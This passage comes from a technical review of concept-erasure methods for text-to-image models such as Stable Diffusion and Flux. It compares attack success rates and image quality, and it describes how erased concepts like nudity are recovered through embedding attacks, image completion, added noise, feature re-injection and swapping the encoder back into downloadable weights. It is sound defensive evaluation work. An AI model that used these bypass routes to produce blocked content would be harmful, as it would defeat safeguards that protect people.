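The unedited model draws a recognisable concept about 78% of the time, and STEREO does so about a third less often. In STEREO's own paper, its FID on everyday captions was at most about two points worse than the unedited model's. The trade-off was faint in Yin and colleagues' table but is strong here, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between the two columns. The two tests differ in concepts and attacks as well as in the quality measure, but a classifier that looks for particular objects and styles is clearly more sensitive to lost quality than an average over COCO.

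Lu and colleagues read the pattern as evidence of two kinds of erasure. Some methods mostly steer the model away from the concept but leave its knowledge of the concept in place, which spares other concepts but lets an attacker steer the model back. Others make the model less likely to draw the concept at all, and this suppression spreads to other things it draws in a similar way. They add that the division is not absolute, and STEREO shows signs of both.

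Chatthee and colleagues confirmed with a different measure that STEREO damages image quality. They generated images for 5,000 COCO captions with both the original and the edited model, and compared the two sets with CMMD. CMMD uses CLIP's image vectors and, unlike FID, does not assume that the vectors are normally distributed. Lower scores are better. PPAA is the paper's own method, and DUO trains the denoiser to prefer safe images to unsafe ones.

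| Nudity erased | UnlearnDiffAtk | CCE | CMMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 92% | 79% | 4.05 |
| ESD | 92% | 69% | 13.94 |
| DUO | 47% | 1% | 6.44 |
| STEREO | 8% | 4% | 139.47 |
| PPAA | 83% | 20% | 1.43 |

STEREO's score is ten times ESD's, although in the STEREO paper its FID was only 1.2 points higher than ESD's. Both evaluations use the same everyday captions, and most of the discrepancy between the two results probably arises because this one compares outputs with the original model's images instead of photographs. Chatthee and colleagues also gave methods that need a list of concepts to preserve only a generic substitute. If they did this for STEREO, their version had far fewer anchor scenes than the published one, which could have worsened its score. But in STEREO's own ablation, cutting the anchors from 200 to one raised FID by only 1.6 points, so this is unlikely to explain a tenfold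 gap.

For celebrities and styles, Chatthee and colleagues also generated 25 images of each of 50 other celebrities or artists. They conclude that protecting close peers, such as Will Smith when the target is Barack Obama, remains unsolved even for methods that do well on everyday captions. Two results from Lee and colleagues support this. When they merged HiRM modules for six painting styles by simple averaging, a classifier still recognised objects in 98.8% of images but the remaining styles in only 65.56%. When they added a text encoder trained only to erase nudity to a denoiser that had forgotten 50 celebrities, recognition of the celebrities they wanted to keep fell from 88.48% to 79.30%.

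### Methods said to avoid the trade-off

*To Erase, or Not to Erase* reports that PARSE achieves robust erasure without sacrificing utility. With nudity erased, its FID is 14.24 and its CLIP score is 31.30, compared with 14.23 and 31.36 for the unedited model. However, these measures are the least able to reveal damage to neighbouring concepts. The paper also tests about 40,000 harmless terms, but PARSE's own search chose them and the method is designed to protect them. The sample images look good. PARSE still generates a tow truck after erasing garbage trucks, while several other methods do not, but this comparison uses a single prompt.

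The same paper proposes a combined score, the Balanced Erasure Utility Score, to show which methods balance the two aims. It is the harmonic mean of

$$1-\frac{\mathrm{ASR}}{100}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{1+\log(1+\mathrm{FID})}.$$

The logarithm shrinks large differences in FID so much that a ruined model can score well. With natural logarithms, S-GRACE without its surrogate term scores 0.307, with 0% attack success and an FID of 91. RECE scores 0.301, with 65.49% attack success and an FID of 14.45, even though it draws ordinary scenes almost as well as the original model and the S-GRACE variant hardly draws them at all.

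HiRM looks like the best exception to Lu and colleagues' pattern. Lee and colleagues repeated two of their tests, one that adds noise during generation and one that has the erased model finish an image the original model began. HiRM produced the erased concept in 7.0% and 9.4% of images, and a classifier recognised the other concepts in 81.1%. This accuracy is three points higher than the unedited model's in Lu and colleagues' tests. Since erasure is unlikely to improve image quality, some of the gap must come from the set-up. Lee and colleagues also copied the other methods' figures, including STEREO's 52.8%, and did not run textual inversion, the search that best separated the methods.

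PPAA has the lowest CMMD in Chatthee and colleagues' table, but UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds against it 83% of the time. They present PPAA as a better way to erase concepts, not as a robust method, and suggest adding STEREO's search stage to it. DUO comes closer to combining image quality with robustness when erasing nudity. It has better preservation than ESD and is much more robust, but they report that it does poorly on celebrities, styles and fictional characters.

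CPE perhaps has the best combination of robustness and image quality in Yin and colleagues' table. Its attack success rate on nudity is lower than that of Receler, RACE or RECE, and it has the best FID and CLIP score of the eight methods. But UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeds against it on three prompts in ten, and anyone with the weights can delete the module that CPE adds.

### What a fair test would report

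A fair test would have one laboratory run the attacks and the quality measures on the same trained models, with the unedited model as a baseline. It would train each method at several strengths, since a single setting shows only one point on the trade-off between robustness and quality. Quality could then be compared at equal robustness, for example where UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds on 20% of prompts. Chatthee and colleagues varied the strength of every method that allowed it. They also chose PPAA's settings using celebrities who do not appear in the test, which few other papers do.

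To measure quality, the test would compare images with both the original model's output and photographs. It would also report how often a classifier recognises generated images of concepts similar to the target, drawn from a list that no method used in training. Similar concepts are harder to list for nudity, but the obvious checks are whether the model still draws clothed people, swimmers and classical statues, and whether it still gets their number and positions right. TIFA, the benchmark on which AdvUnlearn lost 13 points, covers number and position.

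Such tests are rare partly because they take so much compute. UnlearnDiffAtk takes about 62 hours per model on the nudity prompts, so testing eight methods at five strengths each would take one GPU about 2,500 hours, or more than three months, for one concept and one attack.

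## Does the robustness hold against attacks left out of training?

Attacks left out of training vary in how much they differ from the attack used in training. The most similar ones search for other words to use in the prompt. Embedding attacks insert vectors that need not match any word, and a few newer tests leave the prompt unchanged and supply a partly denoised image, extra noise or internal activations. Adversarial training usually helps against word searches and much less against embedding attacks, unless the method itself trained on such vectors.

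### Other searches for words

In a prompt attack, the tester can choose only which real tokens the model reads. In the AdvUnlearn paper, Zhang and colleagues ran three such attacks on their finished models: UnlearnDiffAtk, PEZ and PH2P (a relative of PEZ with a different objective). The table also includes their results for the embedding attack CCE.

| Concept erased by AdvUnlearn | PEZ | PH2P | UnlearnDiffAtk | CCE |
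|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 3.52% | 5.63% | 21.13% | 39.44% |
| Van Gogh | 0% | 0% | 2% | 28% |
| Church | 2% | 4% | 6% | 36% |
| Parachute | 0% | 0% | 14% | 48% |
| Tench | 0% | 2% | 4% | 24% |
| Garbage truck | 4% | 6% | 8% | 44% |

PEZ succeeded on 5 of the 142 nudity prompts and PH2P on 8. These low rates are weak evidence of robustness because the comparison has no figures for ESD or the unedited model under the same two attacks. PEZ is also at a disadvantage because it picks words by their meaning in the original CLIP, and AdvUnlearn has changed how the model encodes those words.

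Zhang and colleagues call UnlearnDiffAtk an unseen attack because its loss differs from the one in their inner attack. But the two losses differ by a term that averages to zero over many noise samples, and both attacks follow gradients through the whole erased model and place new tokens in front of the prompt. The main differences are that UnlearnDiffAtk must produce real tokens, adds three to five of them instead of one, and fits them to each test prompt instead of to the concept's name.

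P4D offers a check, because it uses the same loss as AdvUnlearn's inner attack. If the loss made an attack familiar, AdvUnlearn should resist P4D better than UnlearnDiffAtk. In the comparison by Yin and colleagues, P4D succeeded on 28 of 142 nudity prompts and UnlearnDiffAtk on 30, which is no difference at all. The other attack-trained methods behave similarly:

| Nudity | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell |
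|---|---|---|---|
| ESD (no inner attack) | 75% | 80% | 26.06% |
| RECE | 64.79% | 65.49% | 13.38% |
| RACE | 49% | 47% | 19.72% |
| Receler | 31.20% | 42.25% | 1.10% |
| CPE | 37.32% | 30.28% | 0% |
| STEREO | 29.58% | 30.99% | 7.75% |
| AdvUnlearn | 19.72% | 21.13% | 16.90% |
| S-GRACE | 14.79% | 12.68% | 5.63% |

RACE, STEREO and S-GRACE train on the noise-fitting loss that UnlearnDiffAtk uses, yet P4D succeeds against them about as often as UnlearnDiffAtk does. The two attacks are nearly the same test, and both resemble most of the inner attacks used in training. A paper that reports only these two gives little evidence about robustness to unfamiliar attacks.

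Ring-A-Bell never uses the erased model, so no method has trained against it. It is also the weakest of the three attacks for nudity. Its success rate against AdvUnlearn ranges from 16.90% in Yin and colleagues' tests to 0% of 95 prompts in the STEREO paper. The gap is too wide to be chance, so the prompt lists or the detectors must have differed.

On violence, Ring-A-Bell succeeded against RACE on 79.21% of prompts, compared with 68% for the white-box attack UnlearnDiffAtk and 75% for P4D, also white-box. Its success rate against ESD was 88.12%, so RACE lowered it only modestly. A tester therefore does not need the weights to defeat RACE on a broad concept. S-GRACE did much better, holding Ring-A-Bell to 6.93%, although UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded against it on 37.62% of prompts.

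Paraphrased prompts are also unfamiliar inputs, and writing them requires no search. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* tests 15 methods with paraphrases of the target, prompts for neighbouring concepts, CCE and UnlearnDiffAtk, and finds Receler and RECE broadly vulnerable across the four. The Receler result is hard to reconcile with the method's own paper, where longer descriptions of the erased class raised detection by less than three points. The two papers used different concepts and prompts, and their disagreement suggests that resistance to one set of paraphrases may not carry over to another.

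### Free vectors

In an embedding attack, the tester can set the numbers that represent a token to values that match no real word. CCE, an attack of this kind, succeeded more often than any prompt attack on every concept in the AdvUnlearn table. It raised the success rate from 4% to 24% for tench and from 8% to 44% for garbage trucks.

Other laboratories found AdvUnlearn even more vulnerable to CCE than Zhang and colleagues did:

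| AdvUnlearn under CCE | Its own paper | STEREO paper | *To Erase, or Not to Erase* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 39.44% | 66.3% | 67.68% |
| Van Gogh | 28% | 51.8% | 54.88% |
| Tench | 24% | 91.0% | not given |
| Garbage truck | 44% | not given | 91.32% |

Miksa and colleagues, who introduced BARRIER, used the STEREO set-up and list the same 66.31% for nudity. Yin and colleagues measured 57.75%. AdvUnlearn's own paper reports the lowest rate for every concept.

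Under UnlearnDiffAtk, AdvUnlearn's attack success rate on nudity is 21.13% in its own paper and 3.40% in the STEREO set-up, which uses other prompts and a stricter detector. Under CCE, the STEREO set-up gives the higher rate. A stricter detector cannot explain that, so the CCE attack was probably stronger there, or the trained models differed.

For objects, the difference in prompts is a likelier explanation. Zhang and colleagues inserted the learned vector into varied descriptions written by GPT-4. The tests in *To Erase, or Not to Erase* follow STEREO in using one short template, "A photo of a" and the object. In a longer description, the other words may draw attention away from the learned vector. The longer prompts would then be an easier test for the defender, and people who want a forbidden image can use short ones.

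CCE succeeds against AdvUnlearn more often than UnlearnDiffAtk does in both evaluations, but the size of the gap is uncertain. CCE succeeds about 20 times as often in the STEREO set-up and about twice as often in AdvUnlearn's own paper.

*To Erase, or Not to Erase* also tested other methods trained against attacks on three concepts. Each cell gives the success rate of CCE, then of UnlearnDiffAtk.

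| | Nudity | Van Gogh | Garbage truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 84.85% / 82.15% | 65.50% / 83.00% | 97.14% / 92.01% |
| RACE | 84.01% / 32.17% | 95.50% / 2.76% | 92.70% / 15.90% |
| RECE | 46.79% / 54.01% | 55.30% / 64.53% | 92.74% / 27.13% |
| AdvUnlearn | 67.68% / 5.42% | 54.88% / 3.98% | 91.32% / 2.03% |
| STEREO | 5.43% / 5.41% | 16.89% / 0% | 9.76% / 0% |
| PARSE | 3.41% / 5.41% | 6.02% / 0% | 8.58% / 0% |

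When the erased concept is garbage trucks, RACE, RECE and AdvUnlearn stop most prompt attacks but give almost no protection against CCE. When it is Van Gogh's style, RACE blocks nearly all prompt attacks, but CCE still recovers the style almost every time.

The table does not independently confirm the STEREO paper's results. Its CCE rates for RACE and RECE on nudity and Van Gogh are within a point of the rates in that paper, and searches that start from random vectors seldom agree that closely. PARSE and STEREO also have an advantage under CCE, because their own searches are nearly the same as CCE's.

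S-GRACE fits the pattern too. Yin and colleagues list vulnerability to CCE among its limitations, and CCE's success rate of 59.86% on nudity is nearly five times UnlearnDiffAtk's. S-GRACE and AdvUnlearn also train on a free vector, which they place before the concept's name, so the kind of input alone doesn't explain STEREO's advantage. Their searches are far shorter than STEREO's, which probably matters, but STEREO also trains a different part of the model and uses a different surrogate. No experiment has yet separated the effects of these differences.

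### Half-finished pictures and extra noise

A tester can also interfere with image generation without changing the prompt. Lu and colleagues tested several methods this way, including two trained against attacks, STEREO and RECE.

Their completion test begins with the original model, which runs the first 5 or 10 of the 50 denoising steps. The erased model then finishes the picture. They also ran the two tests mentioned earlier, in which the model fills in a missing part of a picture or generates with extra noise. The noise test computes each new latent as

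$$z_{t-1}=D_\theta(z_t)+\eta\,\sigma_t\,\epsilon,$$

where $D_\theta(z_t)$ is the result of the denoising update, $\epsilon$ is fresh random noise and $\sigma_t$ is the amount that an ordinary random sampler would add. The tester tries seven values of $\eta$ between 1.0 and 1.85.

The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept, averaged over 13 objects and styles. The last row instead gives the CLIP similarity between the filled region and the concept.

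| | UCE | RECE | ESD-u | STEREO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 4.4% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 26.8% | 7.2% | 16.6% | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| Textual inversion | 71.2% | 58.2% | 31.8% | 6.3% | 0.6% |
| Extra noise | 21.9% | 13.0% | 27.7% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Completion after 5 steps | 42.7% | 36.5% | 32.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Completion after 10 steps | 62.1% | 45.4% | 36.9% | 21.2% | 3.2% |
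| Similarity of filled region | 26.9 | 26.3 | 23.9 | 22.7 | 24.8 |

The comparison between RECE and UCE is the most informative because RECE is UCE with an inner attack added, so the difference between their columns is roughly the effect of that attack. It cut UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate by 73%, but textual inversion's by only 18% and the five-step completion rate by 15%. The two methods have almost the same results for inpainting. RECE's inner attack therefore blocked many wordings but left most of the model's ability to draw the concept intact, as one would expect from an edit confined to the layers that take the text as input.

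STEREO did much better. Extra noise brought the concept back in only 1.1% of cases, and the regions it filled in resembled the concept least. But Lu and colleagues show a church that reappeared with extra noise after textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk had both failed on the same prompt and starting noise, so some failures don't show in the averages.

STEREO's clearest weakness appeared in the completion test. When the original model ran the first five steps, the STEREO model finished the concept in 3.2% of images, and after ten steps it did so in 21.2%. Gradient ascent reached only 3.2% after ten steps, so the starting picture alone does not decide the outcome. STEREO seems to prevent the model from starting a picture of the concept more reliably than from finishing one.

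This weakness matters little to a company that only sells access to a model, because the test requires the original model for the first ten steps, and anyone who has the original can use it for all 50. The test measures what the erased model can still do, which is also relevant to how easily someone could train the concept back in.

Lu and colleagues give a theoretical argument for the noise test. They point out that random noise lets the process reach regions that a deterministic process would miss. If the model retains traces of the concept there, the probability of drawing it is above zero. But the argument assumes that the traces exist, and the probability may still be too small to matter, so the measured rates are needed as evidence.

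Those rates depend partly on the number of tries. Deterministic sampling almost never produced the erased concept, while two ordinary samplers that add noise produced it in about 13% of images from ESD-u and 20% from ESD-x. The stronger noise raised these rates to 27.7% and 30.7%, but the tester also kept the best of several images. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a noise test with a single image per prompt, using prompts that no longer produced the concept on the erased model, and recovered it 4% of the time on average.

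### Putting internal features back

Shi and colleagues mainly contribute a test called SAE-Audit, in which the tester controls the activations inside the denoiser. The test uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

The test compares pairs of prompts that describe the same scene and differ only in the target, such as a cat or a dog in a street. From the original model, the autoencoder learns which features respond to the target. The tester then selects the features whose response weakened most after erasure, ten in each of three blocks of the denoiser. During generation with the erased model, every activation $h$ in those blocks becomes

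$$h'=h+\alpha\,\sigma\odot(W_d\,\pi).$$

The vector $\pi$ contains the original model's average response on the selected features, $W_d$ maps it back to activations, $\sigma$ restores the scale, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The same displacement applies at every location and step, whatever the prompt. Shi and colleagues set it using some scenes and tested it on others.

The experiments applied six erasure methods to 13 concepts, and 67 of the 78 combinations erased the concept well enough to test. A concept counted as coming back if the intervention beat an equally strong random one by 20 percentage points. This happened in 22 combinations under one rule for choosing the blocks, 37 under another, and 40 under at least one. Those 40 were 26 of the 28 combinations for objects and nudity, and 14 of the 39 for styles and copyrighted characters or logos. For nudity, the intervention's success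 rate was between 48% and 77%, compared with at most 6% for random features.

These results are exploratory, because the researchers changed some choices after seeing test results and the total of 40 uses the better rule for each combination. A fresh run with settings fixed beforehand gave weaker results. For cats erased with UCE, the detector found cats in 7 of 48 images (15%), down from 76% in the exploratory run, and in none for random features. In a separate sample for that combination, human raters found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 images, compared with one of 20 for random features. Detectors also counted fragments, such as cat fur without a cat.

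The results are hard to interpret because the displacement carries information from the original model. It can produce the concept even when the prompt does not mention it, so Shi and colleagues leave open how much knowledge the erased model kept. But a displacement that is identical at every location contains no shapes, so when a whole cat appears in the right scene, the erased model's weights must have supplied much of the information needed to draw it.

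None of the six methods has an inner attack, so the test gives no direct evidence yet about attack-trained models. But the six do include the starting points of several such models. RACE begins from ESD, RECE begins from UCE, and Li and colleagues added RECE's loop to SPEED. Running the audit before and after the adversarial stage would show whether that stage removes the ability to draw a concept or only blocks more ways of asking for it. AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE do not change the denoiser, so any test that bypasses the text encoder should show that the denoiser can still draw the concept.

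### The comparison with image classifiers

Researchers found this problem in image classifiers soon after adversarial training became standard. A classifier trained against tiny changes to every pixel often fails when someone changes a few pixels strongly or rotates the picture slightly, because the attack used in training doesn't search those changes.

The set of perturbations that RACE allows has an odd boundary. Each of the 59,136 entries of the text embedding can move by up to 0.1, so a perturbation in the set can be as long as $0.1\sqrt{59{,}136}\approx24$. But a perturbation that moves a single entry by 0.2 is outside the set, even though its length is only 0.2.

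The next table shows how much each method reduced the success of three attacks on nudity, compared with its closest non-adversarial method (UCE for RECE and ESD for the others). The rates come from the STEREO paper, and Miksa and colleagues repeat most of them.

| | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | CCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 29% | 68% | 4% |
| RECE | 25% | 74% | 34% |
| AdvUnlearn | 92% | 100% | 23% |
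| STEREO | 90% | 94% | 95% |

Miksa and colleagues explain the low rates of AdvUnlearn and STEREO by the fact that both methods optimise directly against these attacks. This is a fair description of STEREO under CCE, but AdvUnlearn never trained against CCE, which succeeds against it on two thirds of the prompts.

In Yin and colleagues' tests, training on free vectors did not reliably protect STEREO against attacks limited to real tokens, even though real tokens are a subset of all vectors. On nudity, CCE succeeded against STEREO on 8 of 142 prompts and UnlearnDiffAtk on 44. Against AdvUnlearn, CCE succeeded on 82 and UnlearnDiffAtk on 30. Each method best resisted the attack most like its own training. As with BARRIER, a prefix fitted to each prompt can get past an edit that blocks single vectors.

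The pattern from image classification therefore holds here too, although part of the robustness carries over. AdvUnlearn is somewhat less vulnerable to CCE than ESD is, and STEREO resists Ring-A-Bell, which was not used in its training. The concepts and detectors vary so much between papers that it is hard to tell how much robustness carries over. The ordering is more certain because it appears within each laboratory's own results.

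### Beyond Stable Diffusion 1.4

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one model released in 2022, and the few tests on newer models are easier. Yin and colleagues applied S-GRACE to SD-XL but tested it only with ordinary prompts, not attacks. The share of images with nudity fell from 11.33% to 5.42%, compared with 10.27% for ESD, and the CLIP score hardly changed. The unedited model rarely drew nudity on those prompts, so there was little to erase. AEGIS, however, was tested against UnlearnDiffAtk on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the attack succeeded about three times as often as on version 1.4.

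Flux, a newer generator with 12 billion parameters, differs more, and *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes why older methods transfer badly to it. Text and image pass through the same attention layers in Flux, so methods that edit separate cross-attention layers have no direct counterpart to edit. Flux also encodes prompts mainly with T5, a language model whose embedding has 256 × 4,096 numbers, about 18 times as many as CLIP's. Fan and colleagues consider this embedding too large for methods that select adversarial prompts during training.

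T5 also captures the meaning of single words poorly. When Fan and colleagues looked for the words closest to "nude" in its vocabulary, they got "lean", "deer" and "girl". Searches like S-GRACE's rely on the encoder to keep attacked prompts close to the concept, so they might drift away from it with T5.

Their own method, EraseAnything++, has no inner attack. It trains a small set of added weights with a version of ESD's loss and penalises attention to the concept's word. It also limits how much each training step may harm unrelated concepts. On ordinary I2P prompts, NudeNet found 182 exposed body parts, compared with 605 for the unedited Flux. The attacks were much more successful:

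| Nudity on Flux | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | ReFlux |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 76.14% | 11.01% | 86.24% |
| ESD-u | 70.64% | 18.34% | 89.91% |
| MACE | 79.81% | 32.11% | 85.32% |
| EraseAnything++ | 68.80% | 22.93% | 86.24% |

Fan and colleagues write that EraseAnything++ has the lowest attack success rate on every benchmark, but their table supports this only for UnlearnDiffAtk. Its lead over ESD-u there is slight. The percentages fit a set of 109 prompts, which would mean 75 attacks succeeded against EraseAnything++ and 77 against ESD-u. ESD does better than EraseAnything++ under Ring-A-Bell, and every method they tested fails on at least 85% of the prompts in ReFlux, another attack set.

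They also ran AdvUnlearn on Flux with ordinary prompts. NudeNet found 203 exposed body parts, compared with 312 for ESD-u and 173 for UCE, and AdvUnlearn's CLIP score fell from 30.87 to 29.13. Their attack results do not include AdvUnlearn, so they do not show whether its inner attack is still useful on Flux. TEA, which trains against a discriminator instead of a search, has been tested more thoroughly on Flux, though with ready-made lists of prompts. Those prompts still succeeded on about a quarter of attempts.

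An erased concept can be absent at the start of a generated video and appear later, a failure that still images cannot have. Fan and colleagues tested for this on Open-Sora, a video model that resembles Flux. On detailed prompts, among videos with no nudity in the first tenth, 7.18% showed it later with EraseAnything++, compared with 23.57% for a version that did not extend the erasure to later frames. With Ring-A-Bell prompts, the detector flagged 8.04% of frames from EraseAnything++, compared with 28.63% for the unedited model and 6.97% for T2VUnlearning, an earlier method for video.

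## Can a robust text encoder protect a denoiser that accepts any embedding?

AdvUnlearn, S-GRACE, TEA and HiRM train only the text encoder and keep the original denoiser. If $T$ is the text encoder, $D$ the denoising process, $p$ the prompt and $z$ the starting noise, the model's image is

$$x=D\big(z,T(p)\big).$$

Encoder-only erasure replaces the text encoder $T$ with a trained encoder $T'$ and leaves the denoiser $D$ unchanged, so $D$ still draws the concept for every embedding that produced it before. The protection holds only if no input makes $T'$ output such an embedding and users cannot bypass $T'$.

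Let $h(z,e)$ be the probability that $D$ draws the concept from the latent $z$ and the text embedding $e$. *TEA* uses a version of this function, averaged over the noise, and notes that it stays fixed throughout training because the denoiser does. If $A$ is the set of pairs $(z,e)$ that a user can bring about, the worst case is

$$\max_{(z,e)\in A}h(z,e).$$

Training the encoder shrinks only $A$, while training the denoiser lowers only $h$. Encoder-only erasure is therefore only as good as the provider's control over $A$, and that control depends on how people use the model.

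| Access | What reaches the denoiser | What encoder-only erasure guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Typed prompts only | Random noise and outputs of $T'$ for real tokens | Every input passes through $T'$, but some prompts may still work |
| Custom token embeddings | Random noise and outputs of $T'$ for any vectors | Every input passes through $T'$, but the user has far more freedom |
| Custom images | A latent made from the user's picture | Nothing about what the picture already contains |
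| Downloadable weights | Anything | Nothing |

### Typed prompts

A prompt has 75 free positions, because start and end markers take up two of the 77. With 49,408 tokens to choose from, there are about $10^{352}$ possible prompts. An ideal encoder would map them all to embeddings with low $h$, but there are too many to check, and no method comes with a proof that its encoder does this.

The evidence comes from test attacks, in which UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on about one in five nudity prompts against both AdvUnlearn and HiRM. An outsider would find it harder to attack a hosted service, because UnlearnDiffAtk needs the model's weights. Kim and Qi also call attacks with access to the model's latents rare in practice. But if the provider uses a published encoder, an outsider can run UnlearnDiffAtk on that encoder with a public denoiser, then enter the resulting prompts into the service.

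### Custom embeddings and images

Some services let users upload a token embedding that stands for a particular pet, person or product. The uploaded vector still passes through $T'$, so a trained encoder could neutralise it. AdvUnlearn often fails to do this, with CCE reaching success rates between 39% and 68% on nudity.

Zhang and colleagues find CCE's success unsurprising because textual inversion, the search method it uses, can represent objects that the model never saw in training. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* tested this possibility and found that textual inversion worked significantly worse for concepts that were poorly represented in the training data. A successful attack is therefore evidence that the denoiser can still draw the concept, an ability that encoder-only erasure always leaves in place.

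If a service accepts finished text embeddings instead of token embeddings, users bypass $T'$ completely and have the original model.

Services that edit pictures open another route. Their software turns the user's picture into a noisy latent and denoises it again, so $z$ already carries the picture's content. *M-ErasureBench* measured these routes on three methods that edit the denoiser or add modules to it. Its testers erased the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how often a detector found the erased class:

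| What the tester supplies | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary prompt with the concept's name | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| A token embedding fitted to the unedited model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| A token embedding fitted to the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| A picture turned back into noise by the unedited model, with an empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| A picture turned back into noise by the erased model, with an empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

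The second and fourth rows are closest to the situation of a hosted service, where users have the public model but not the erased one. Receler resisted embeddings fitted to the public model, but its inner attack did not help much when the concept was supplied as an image.

*M-ErasureBench* includes no encoder-only method, but the formula predicts how one would perform on pictures. An empty prompt gives the trained encoder no words to act on. As long as its output for that prompt is close to the original encoder's, the unchanged denoiser will redraw the picture about as well as the unedited model would.

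### Downloadable weights

Anyone who downloads the model can replace the robust encoder with the original. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP's encoder, which OpenAI published separately. The swap restores the original model exactly, without any training or search. Zhang and colleagues present the ease of plugging in their encoder as an advantage, but it is just as easy to remove. The modules that Receler and CPE add have the same weakness, since deleting them leaves the original denoiser.

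Changes to the denoiser's weights are harder to undo than changes to the text encoder. This makes little difference for Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose original weights are public, but it matters to a developer who erases a concept before releasing a new model. Outsiders would have no original denoiser to restore and would have to train the concept back in. If the developer erased the concept only in a standard CLIP encoder, outsiders could replace that encoder in minutes.

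The usual robustness tests do not cover attackers who can replace parts of the model, so a low attack success rate is no evidence of protection against them. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* assumes that the attacker cannot modify the weights, because fine-tuning on enough pictures would trivially restore the concept. *TEA* makes the same assumption and leaves resistance to retraining for future work. In the HiRM paper, Lee and colleagues accordingly describe the intended use as "provider- or platform-controlled deployments".

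### The case for training only the encoder

Defenders of encoder-only erasure can reply that most people only type prompts. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* argues that removing a concept from the text embedding is enough to keep it out of the images. The paper also argues that even small changes to the U-Net can have unexpected effects, because the U-Net is complex and runs about 50 times per image. The argument for editing only the text embedding holds when every embedding comes from the trained encoder and every latent starts as random noise. A provider that accepts only typed prompts can enforce both conditions.

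The second argument is that in the AdvUnlearn experiments, training the denoiser gave less robustness than training the text encoder at similar image quality. That comparison used one loss and one kind of inner attack. AEGIS trains the denoiser with a different surrogate and resisted the same attack better than AdvUnlearn's encoder did, so AdvUnlearn's weak denoiser result is probably due more to its loss than to a limit of denoisers.

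The third argument is that a single trained encoder can serve many models, so a provider doesn't have to train each one separately. But if several services use the same encoder, a prompt that gets past it on one is more likely to work on the others.

### How HiRM redirects the encoder

HiRM is a useful case because it erases concepts with little compute and no inner attack, and Lee and colleagues tested it both alone and with denoiser erasure. HiRM trains only the first of the text encoder's 12 blocks but computes the loss at the last one.

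Let $h_t$ be the vector at token $t$ in the last block, for a prompt of $m$ tokens that contains the concept. One version of the method, HiRM-R, minimises

$$\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^{m}\|h_t-c\,\hat r_t\|^2,$$

where $\hat r_t$ is a random vector of length one and $c=500$ scales it. The other version, HiRM-S, replaces $c\,\hat r_t$ with a meaningful destination $s_t$. For a painter's style, this is the vector of a broader category, such as "painting" for Van Gogh.

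Nudity has no obvious broader category, so Lee and colleagues compute a destination embedding instead. They take pairs of prompts that differ only in nudity, such as "naked woman in the apartment" and "woman in the apartment", and use the difference between their embeddings as a nudity direction. They subtract this direction from the vectors of a nudity-related prompt. The idea comes from Ring-A-Bell, which adds such a direction to build attack prompts.

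Measuring the loss in the last block preserves much more image quality. Lee and colleagues trained the first block with the loss at different depths and counted flagged images on 931 I2P prompts:

| Where the loss applies | Flagged images | CLIP score (×100) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 24.81% | 31.0 |
| First block | 0.75% | 18.7 |
| Last block | 2.47% | 30.1 |

With the loss in the first block, the model produced almost no nudity but also lost most of its ability to follow captions. The first block handles basic features that many concepts share, so pushing its output in random directions damages all of them. With the loss in the last block, training can change the first block in ways that mainly affect the final meaning of the chosen prompts.

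HiRM keeps the original denoiser, yet it has low rates on two tests from Lu and colleagues, one that finishes pictures the original model had begun and one that draws with extra noise. These results don't contradict the composition argument, because both tests still use text. In the first, HiRM ran the remaining 45 of 50 denoising steps with an embedding from its own encoder, which left plenty of steps to steer the picture elsewhere. The tests therefore measure how well the encoder steers, and they would overstate HiRM's safety when a user supplies a picture and no prompt. Lee and colleagues also report no result for the harder version of the first test, in which the original model develops the pictures for ten steps.

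### HiRM in FLUX

FLUX's denoiser takes the outputs of two text encoders, so its image is $D(z,T_1(p),T_2(p))$. According to *TEA*, CLIP supplies a single vector that summarises the prompt, and T5 supplies a vector for each token. When Lee and colleagues replaced only CLIP with the HiRM-R version, Ring-A-Bell's success rate on 16-token prompts more than halved, to 37.89%. With Basu and colleagues' edit of a single CLIP matrix, the rate was 57.89%, so how well swapping the encoder works depends on the encoder method.

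More than a third of the attacks still worked, probably because T5 continued to pass the concept to the denoiser. A defender has to secure every encoder that feeds the denoiser.

### Erasing in both places

Combining the two kinds of erasure both shrinks $A$ and lowers $h$. An attack through typed prompts then works only if the trained encoder can still produce an embedding that the edited denoiser turns into the concept.

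Lee and colleagues put the HiRM-R encoder into FLUX models whose denoisers had already been edited with ESD, Concept Ablation or EraseAnything (the predecessor of EraseAnything++). They describe the combined effect as synergistic. One way to check this is to compare the measured attack success rate with the rate expected if the two defences failed independently. That expected rate is $r_1r_2/r_0$, where $r_0$ is the success rate on the unedited model, $r_1$ the rate with the edited denoiser alone and $r_2$ the rate with the trained encoder alone.

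| Denoiser | Ring-A-Bell, alone | With HiRM-R | If independent | MMA, alone | With HiRM-R | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.42% | 37.89% | | 25.40% | 9.70% | |
| ESD | 41.05% | 12.63% | 17.6% | 7.10% | 3.30% | 2.7% |
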